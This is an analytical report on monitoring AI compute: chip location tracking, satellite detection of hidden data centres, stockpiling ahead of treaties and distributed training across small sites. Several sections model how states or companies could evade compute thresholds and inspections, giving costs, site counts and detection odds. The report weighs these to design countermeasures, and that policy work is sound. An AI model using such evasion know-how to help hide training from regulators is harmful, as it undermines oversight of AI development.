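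Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health of data centres. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it will require the software for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software assesses location using network delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

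Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny fraction of those in use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not said what will happen to customers who don't comply. The requirement also doesn't apply to companies based in the United States or to buyers that aren't neoclouds. Hao Global, the Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, would have been exempt because it was based in the United States.

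### Objections and replies

Critics worry that a tracking feature would give attackers a new way into the chips, and Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area), and that a publicly documented location check is not a backdoor. This answers the fear of remote shutdown under the bill, but not under Foster's planned licences. It also doesn't rule out ordinary bugs, which any software that responds to outside messages can have. Owners of data centres with no outside connection could choose on-site audits instead.

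The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, than against location checks in general. A timed reply reveals a chip's identity and approximate position but nothing about its work. Fleet Intelligence also sends measurements of power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says that customers can customise this data and that the software can't change how a chip operates. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

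American companies also fear losing sales. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve America's lead in AI. Foreign customers might turn to chips without the feature. They have few alternatives now, since Huawei makes few chips and Chinese buyers want them too. That could change over the several years it would take for tracked chips to become the majority.

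Supporters argue that tracking would make exports easier, because officials could approve sales to countries like Malaysia with less fear of diversion. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the new export rules had added a time-consuming layer of compliance for honest customers. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get their licences.

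## Hidden data centres and chips set aside in advance

Unlike a smuggler, a government that wants to hide AI chips can buy them openly, build on land it controls, generate its own electricity and refuse entry to foreign inspectors. Location checks would do little against such a government, because they work only if a chip's owner lets the chip reply. If two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know how large a site the other could hide and how many chips it could set aside before the agreement began.

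### What a large site shows from outside

Epoch AI publishes a map of 96 large AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW, above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the map covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier it covered about 15%, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. They use satellite images to locate it, follow its construction and measure it.

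From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse. The researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Cooling gives the best measure of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers estimate each unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

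IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model once gave an impossible 1.5 GW because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

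Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, the largest site on the map by power, has 1,037 MW and about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1.1 million. A monitor who knew only a site's power could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by about half, even among the newest data centres.

Permits can provide details that images don't show. Because backup generators pollute the air, American developers normally need a permit that lists the number and size of the generators they will install. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes Chinese permit documents in which data centre operators in Xinjiang and Qinghai told local authorities that they planned to use H100 and H200 chips, which US rules restricted. The documents don't show whether the operators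 obtained the chips. Operators would also have more reason to keep such plans out of public files if an international agreement banned the plans.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a study from the Federation of American Scientists, tested what images add to official statements. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was at best nearing completion in August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

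In both cases, the observers already knew where to look. FAS considers satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown sites or watching what happens inside finished ones. But very large sites take a long time to build, which gives a monitor more time to notice them. The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a capacity of 1 GW. Pictures of open foundations can also show where the rows of computers will stand, which the roof later hides.

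### Where the search breaks down

Epoch AI says its map of data centres can miss sites under 100 MW, which are less likely to attract news coverage but together could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. It can also miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external cooling but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Even when Epoch AI has found a building, it often can't tell who uses it, because many contracts between AI companies and cloud providers are secret. A monitor who had found every large building would therefore still need another way to learn whose training runs are inside.

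*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for satellite detection at around 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, a data centre normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

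The table combines their description with the assumptions used earlier, under which 3,900 H100s complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows outside | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 years | 96 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 1 year | 10 years |
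| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large campus | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Within about a year, a single site near the limit of detection could complete a training run above every threshold now in law. A 100-chip site could not do this alone, though a state could try to link many of them.

The 10 MW figure rests on one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would draw about 6 MW, which falls in this gap. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods than those used in public research.

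Electricity records also may not distinguish a data centre from other sites. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW. Worldwide, there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Utility records also miss electricity generated on site, and a foreign monitor would need the utility's cooperation to see them.

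Combining detection methods helps because they fail for different reasons. A site that looks like an ordinary factory may use far more electricity than a factory would, and a site with its own generators may have visible exhaust stacks or fuel deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect hiding one near the upper end to be difficult.

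### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings because of these limits and the narrow supply chain. They also point out that the rules concern what chips do, which makes tracking chips the more direct approach. A state could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each and train a large model without any large building for a satellite to find.

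Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitor's work into three tasks: keeping known chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors can watch each known chip, and governments could halt production at the few factories involved if tracking failed. The third task becomes much harder, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

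Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, though, because purchase records don't show where chips are now, and a government could order companies with accurate records to hand over some of their chips.

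If tracking of new chips works, a hidden stock can't grow after the agreement starts. The monitor then has to find only the chips the other side set aside beforehand, so it matters a great deal how much warning that side had.

### Stockpiling before the rules begin

Negotiating and ratifying an agreement takes months or years, and setting up inspections takes longer. Any chip a state hides during that time is more valuable than usual, because the state will soon be unable to get more. Announcing future monitoring therefore gives states a reason to stockpile chips.

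Word of the US controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked about six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Those purchases were legal at the time, but a state preparing to cheat on an agreement would also have to keep its purchases out of records that the other side would later examine.

If a state acquires S chips a month, diverts a share f of them without raising suspicion, and has L months of warning, its hidden stock is

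H = f × S × L

Suppose a state acquires 100,000 H100-equivalents a month and can divert 5% of them. With a year's warning, it can set aside 60,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. With three months' warning, it can set aside only 15,000, and the same run takes nearly eight months. If monitors had already been comparing sales with installed chips, the state might also have been able to divert only a much smaller share.

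A monitor can reduce the reward for hiding chips in advance by collecting sales and delivery records before negotiations start, or by requiring each side to account for chips it acquired since some earlier date. Both depend on records that someone kept at the time. Hidden chips also wear out. If 5% fail each year and the state can't replace them, about 40% of the stock is gone after ten years.

### The Plan A estimates

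The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) works through this problem for an agreement between the United States and China. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from about 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

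Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the governments would find most existing chips because they are in sites so large that they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Officials would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group expects about 1.5% of existing chips to stay hidden.

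The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing.

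The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. The median estimate at publication was about 1.5 million, not accounting for the chance that the United States detects the project. In the branch where China builds a secret site under a hydroelectric dam, the project has about 500,000. Either figure is very large compared with what a training threshold requires. On the earlier assumptions, 500,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a week.

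These forecasts concern a hypothetical agreement and depend heavily on the assumption that American enforcement is competent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the scenario's range. The comparison is imperfect because the smuggling went on for longer than a year, the chips went to many owners, and investigators have plenty of evidence of the smuggling. But the late inspection in the Supermicro case fell well short of the enforcement the scenario assumes.

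The percentages are also easy to misread, because Alexander switches from 98.5% of all existing chips to 98.5% of China's chips. If China owned 5% of the world's total, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing would equal 2% to 28% of China's. Hiding 28% would leave a very large gap in Chinese companies' records, unless most of the chips came from smugglers abroad.

In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. Epoch AI's outside researchers have mapped about 46%. Some of the gap exists because Epoch AI has a small team and relies on public sources, but the remaining coverage would have to come from declarations and company records. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such a system isn't "trustless", because each side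 must still trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. The objection seems right about the starting count, where an error would be hardest to correct later.

### Ideas leak, chips do not

A hidden project of this size might not achieve much. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that it both stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10%. In the scenario, it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, whereas an open race would have got there around 2031. One reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do about one year's work. The reply was that progress depends mostly on computing power, and the hidden project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, 200 times what the project has.

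Ideas are much harder to contain than chips. The plan requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could read about every new method. The group proposes steering progress towards larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. It also hopes to favour methods that are hard to transfer, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed together with particular chips.

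Critics doubt that this would hold for a decade. By some estimates, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. If someone discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a secret site with hundreds of thousands of chips would have ample computing, and an efficient enough method might not need a large site. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden leaps of this kind, using far less computing than usual, have been rare, and that nothing in the plan makes them more likely.

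The disagreement is mainly about how much AI progress depends on scale. If it depends mostly on scale, a secret project with 1% of the chips falls further behind every year. If a few published ideas can replace a great deal of computing, the same project could suddenly become dangerous without leaving any new physical trace for the monitor to notice. Even without such a breakthrough, ordinary improvements in algorithms support the critics, because they let the project do more each year with the same chips.

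Restricting computing much more severely than Plan A does, even to the point of dismantling the chip industry, would slow the research that leaks to a hidden project, but it would also make the project's chips a larger share of the world's computing power. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would be negligible next to Plan A's vast licensed data centres, but it might lead the world if everyone else had given up their chips.

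A cheat may also have aims other than winning. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States, so it might sign and run a secret project regardless of the project's chances of winning. The 10% figure doesn't bear on this argument because it covers only the chance of winning. China would still have to weigh the extra insurance from a secret project against the risk that discovery would end the agreement and restart a race in which it is behind.

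### Informants and short-notice inspections

The longer a secret project takes, the more chances a monitor has to find it. A site with a 0.5% chance of discovery each month has a 45% chance of being discovered within ten years, and at 2% a month the chance is 91%. Much of that risk would come from people who know about the project. If there are 300 of them and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 95%. If a state vets them well enough to cut each person's yearly chance to one in 10,000, the ten-year chance falls to 26%.

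Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedents. These methods work less well for small sites, which employ fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that make data centre equipment, since a hidden site needs many specialised components besides chips.

A tip or a suspicious image rarely proves that a building is a hidden data centre, so the monitor needs a way to look inside. Suppose one hidden site is among 1,000 similar buildings and the agreement allows 50 inspections a year. Choosing buildings at random gives a 5% chance of finding it each year. If intelligence narrows the list to 25, inspectors can visit all of them within six months.

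An owner given notice of an inspection can prepare for it, as the alleged smugglers did before the Supermicro inspection. The owner could not remove the cooling plant of a 60 MW site in a day, but a day may be enough to move some chips or change what they are computing. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras to show whether owners tamper with chips or remove them, and checks that new data centres contain no hidden rooms.

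Access to declared sites is not enough to find hidden ones, as nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran showed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed its secret uranium enrichment programme. The agency later gained the power to visit undeclared places at short notice, but only in states that accept this. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, became public in 2009 after Western intelligence agencies had found it. The IAEA now also has its own satellite imagery team, which FAS cites as a model for AI agreements.

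Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium long after someone has moved it, because it leaves tiny particles that a laboratory can identify. AI inspectors would have no comparable trace of chips to look for. If they arrived too late, they might find an empty hall with unusually heavy cooling and power connections, which would justify more questions but wouldn't prove what the hall had contained.

Agreements can also end before a slow search succeeds. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years after it took effect. Alexander draws on this record to argue that the United States and China should finish what they want to do under Plan A within a decade or two. If an agreement collapsed after two years, a secret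 project that needed more than a decade would have gained little from it, but the project's owner would start the new race with chips that the other side had not counted.

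## Training split across many small sites

An evader who can't hide one large data centre may turn to distributed training, building many small sites and training a single model across all of them over ordinary network links. A site with 16 H100s draws about 24 kW, as much as 20 households, so it is unlikely to stand out in satellite images or electricity records. The main difficulty is making the sites work together, which recent research has made easier.

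### A treaty with a 16-chip limit

The strictest proposal for registering chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It limits the size of training runs:

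| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Each government would also have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own one. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, compared with about six years for 10^24 under the assumptions used earlier for other sites. Their estimate is shorter because they assume lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and chips that reach half their peak performance instead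 of a third.

A lower limit would catch more evaders, but monitors would struggle to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

The limit also fits the ban on new models better than the ban on further training. At the assumed speed, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so a single unregistered cluster could break the ban on further training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they have released many of them for anyone to download.

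### How training works with little communication

In an ordinary training run, each chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before taking the next step. They do this so often that they need very fast links, so they are normally kept in one building. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that using this method over home internet connections to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from 2024, would take about 5,000 years.

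Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps. The sites then exchange the changes to their copies, average them, and continue from the averaged model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Developers can reduce the traffic further by compressing the changes before sending them.

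Splitting training across small sites weakens a rule based on cluster size, because the rule works only if training a large model takes a large cluster. If the sites can train together over ordinary internet links, an evader can keep each one below the limit and still train a model above the FLOP threshold. The MIRI treaty forbids this, since it counts any chips networked to work together as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a monitor who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

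The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is worse than a model that all the chips trained together. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a single cluster.

Communicating less often makes the drift worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a slow connection, exchanging updates a tenth as often raised the share of time the chips spent computing from 36% to 85%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 19 to 28.

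Large companies already use distributed training openly. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. European governments have an interest in it too. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) suggests it as a way to combine clusters that are individually too small for the most advanced models. A monitor therefore can't treat distributed training by itself as a sign of evasion.

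### The largest real run

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, is the best evidence that training split across many small sites works at scale over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed chips, with up to 20 sites contributing at once. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system checked and rewarded contributions. The chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing, so they lost little time waiting for data.

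Covenant-72B scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It got 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama, but did worse on two of the common-sense tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B. Differences in the training data make the comparison imprecise.

Rahman estimates that training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the most for any published run of this kind. It is not the record for model size, since 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. The Covenant-72B run used about half of the MIRI treaty's limit, a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one.

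Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size would have to register under MIRI's treaty, so the run doesn't show that sites below the registration limit could train such a model.

### What staying below the limit would cost

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated an evader who keeps every site within the 16-chip limit, uses consumer internet connections and has plenty of money. The simulation rests on a simple equation:

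useful compute = raw compute × η × χ

Raw compute is the number of operations the chips perform. Useful compute is the number a single well-run cluster would need to produce an equally good model. The factor η is the share of compute that remains useful when the work is split across sites, and χ is the share that remains useful when the model is the wrong size.

The first factor, η, combines several losses. Infrequent synchronisation wastes 2–10% of the computing in the runs that Rahman modelled, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many different copies of the model usually wastes much more, leaving 15–90% of the computing useful, depending mainly on the number of sites and the size of the model.

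The second factor, χ, reflects the limited memory at each site. For any amount of computing, one balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from works best. An evader whose sites are too small to hold a large model ends up training a small one on far more text than it can use well. Spreading each copy of the model over several sites allows a larger model but adds another loss of efficiency.

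Rahman gives the evader up to two years. That limit comes from an earlier formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer who waits and then trains on better equipment will overtake one who started early. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes a treaty would slow all three, which extends the limit to about 740 days.

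| Threshold | Hardware cost | Number of sites | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI treaty) | $1.6 million | Two | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | Dozens | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion | Thousands | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that an evader could get past every existing or proposed threshold with unregistered hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers calls the costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive". That seems right for the two lower thresholds, but the highest needs closer examination.

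### Does $3.8 billion buy a frontier model?

In the largest simulated run, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Splitting the work reduces the useful computation to 39% of that, which is the 10^26 in the table. The model is also much too small for so much computing, which reduces the useful computation to 21% of the remainder, or 2.1 × 10^25, about 8% of the operations performed.

At Rahman's prices, $1 million of hardware at a single site can perform about 10^24 FLOP in two years, so 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million there, less than 1% of the cost of the distributed version. For the European threshold, the evader pays $31 million for useful computing that would cost about $6 million at one site.

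The evader also gains little from extra spending at the top of the range. Going from $31 million to $3.8 billion multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the useful compute by only about 3.3. The resulting compute matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. A model trained today with that much compute would be considerably stronger than GPT-4 because algorithms and data have improved, but it would still be far weaker than one that could be trained with 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster.

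The headline is legally true but misleading as a measure of ability. Laws generally count the operations performed, and by that count the simulated runs exceed the thresholds by even more than the table suggests, because Rahman's targets already allow for the compute lost by splitting the work. Useful compute is a better guide for a regulator who cares about what the finished model can do.

The simulation is also better supported for smaller runs. The run that breaks the MIRI limit needs two sites and less than three times the compute of Covenant-72B. The larger runs go well beyond any experiment. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 sites, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many sites. More cautious assumptions about the loss from spreading one model over several sites halve the useful compute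 at around 2,000 sites.

Some other assumptions favour the evader. A 10^26 FLOP training run would need tens of trillions of words and word fragments of good text, more than anyone has gathered from the open web, and reusing text would make the model somewhat worse. Rahman also assumes that all sites finish each round at the same time, though published methods can handle sites that run late or fail.

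Other assumptions make the simulation underestimate distributed training. It includes only published techniques, and Covenant-72B beat several of its predictions. The project compressed its updates almost ten times as much as Rahman originally assumed, with little loss of quality. Rahman also notes that developers often prefer a model that is somewhat too small for its training compute, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. The sizing penalty is therefore too large for the smaller runs. But the largest simulated model has had about 50 times the ideal amount of training, so this preference doesn't justify the 10^26 result.

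The costs also depend on the 16-chip limit, which no law imposes. The European and Californian rules apply to models and don't require anyone to register a cluster. The 2023 US executive order did cover clusters, but only above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Under rules like these, an evader could use much larger sites, which would make distributed training far more efficient. But without a treaty to slow progress, a two-year run would be out of date before it finished. Finishing it in four and a half months would take more than five times as many chips, even before counting the efficiency lost by adding sites.

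### More sites, more chances of discovery

Each additional site gives a monitor another chance to detect the evader. At the invented rate used earlier, a monitor has a 0.5% chance of discovering each site each month. If discoveries are independent, it has about a 6% chance of finding a single site within a year. Running 100 sites for a year adds up to 1,200 site-months, so the chance that the monitor finds at least one is 1 − 0.995^1200, or 99.8%.

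That rate is probably too high for a site that uses as much power as 20 households. At 0.01% a month, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 sites within a year falls to about 11%. Splitting a project into 100 parts therefore helps the evader only if each part is more than 100 times harder to find than the whole. That is plausible for detection through satellite images and power records, but much less so for detection through purchase records and leaks, because a distributed project needs more chips and staff than a central one.

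An evader also gains little by rushing, because running twice as many sites for half as long creates the same exposure. Using fewer sites wastes less computing on drift, so a slower run needs fewer site-months in total. Rahman expects some evaders, including those who train the most capable models, to choose long runs for reasons like this, even though long runs give whistleblowers and investigators more time to act.

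Finding one site may not stop the run, because some newer training methods let the remaining sites continue when individual sites are lost. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time.

The smallest violations are the hardest to catch. The simulated 10^24 FLOP run needs only two sites for two years, or 48 site-months. Even at the generous detection rate of 0.5% per site-month, the monitor has a 21% chance of finding at least one site.

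### Countermeasures

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state evaders, how well they would work against states, and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
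| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

None of them rates high against a state. Whistleblower programmes drop from high to low because one country's rewards and legal protections don't easily reach people who work on another government's secret project.

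In the simulation, cutting connection speed to a tenth of the assumed level makes a 10^25 run about 90 times as expensive. But to impose this limit, a government would have to hold household internet far below current speeds, and determined evaders could probably still get faster lines. Traffic monitoring works poorly because most internet traffic is encrypted and the sites exchange less data than an ordinary household connection can carry. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still lists internet providers as possible helpers but warns that competent evaders might get around them.

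A chip registry suits this problem well because splitting a run wastes computing, so the evader needs more chips. A 10^26 run would need tens of thousands of unregistered chips, and financial investigators could notice the billions of dollars spent on them. The same tools would probably miss the few dozen chips in a 10^24 run. A chip feature that limits fast communication to approved groups of chips would obstruct distributed training directly, but no current chip has one.

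The original MIRI rule measured a cluster only by its computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an evader could stay below the speed limit and still hold a large model at each site. Rahman proposed also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI has since added this to its definition.

The memory limit shrinks the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The evader then needs about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. The cost of a 10^25 FLOP run rises by roughly 50%, from $31 million to about $46 million, and MIRI says the cost of frontier-scale runs nearly doubles.

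An evader who can spend $31 million can probably spend $46 million, so the limit works more by raising the risk of discovery than by raising costs. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a monitor has a 0.05% chance of discovering each site each month, it has a 45% chance of finding at least one of 100 sites within a year, and a 95% chance if there are 500 sites. The burden on others is small because ordinary research workstations and the eight-chip H100 servers that many companies use stay below the limit.

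Barnett notes that governments could lower the 16-chip limit if the memory limit were not enough, but that this would mean more intrusive tracking. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility. An eight-chip limit would cover many more universities and small companies, and the newly covered clusters would be even harder to find than those with 16 chips.

### Will compute thresholds survive?

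Researchers disagree about how much distributed training matters for regulation. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about it are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train frontier models, even across several locations. Chips are scarce, splitting a run is expensive, and governments can track these companies' purchases however many buildings they use. They also expect a secret network to need new fibre-optic cables, and construction on that scale is hard to hide.

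This argument is strongest for the most advanced models. Rahman's own figures support it, since the evader pays billions for useful computing that one site could supply for about $21 million. It is weaker for a 10^25 run, because far more than a dozen organisations could afford $31 million. The point about cables doesn't apply to methods that run over the ordinary internet. In the same article, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, calls training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Covenant-72B, a fairly large model, has since been trained over such links, but it was not a frontier model and its participants used data-centre chips.

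Epoch AI takes a position in between. It expects volunteers to struggle to gather enough chips, but doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. Their computing had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, and at those rates would take another five and a half years to catch up.

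Past projects suggest how much computing power volunteers could supply. Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for protein research, peaked at about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Volunteers' machines are also becoming more usable for training. In June 2026 the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of different graphics chips, including gaming chips, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

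Community-run training projects matter to monitors even though they aren't evading anything. Their developers publish the methods, which a secret project could use. The projects may also produce capable models with no single owner whom a regulator could hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training and distinguish it from distributed training, in which one organisation controls all the sites. Governments could stop a distributed run by acting against that organisation, but a fully decentralised run might have nobody in charge.

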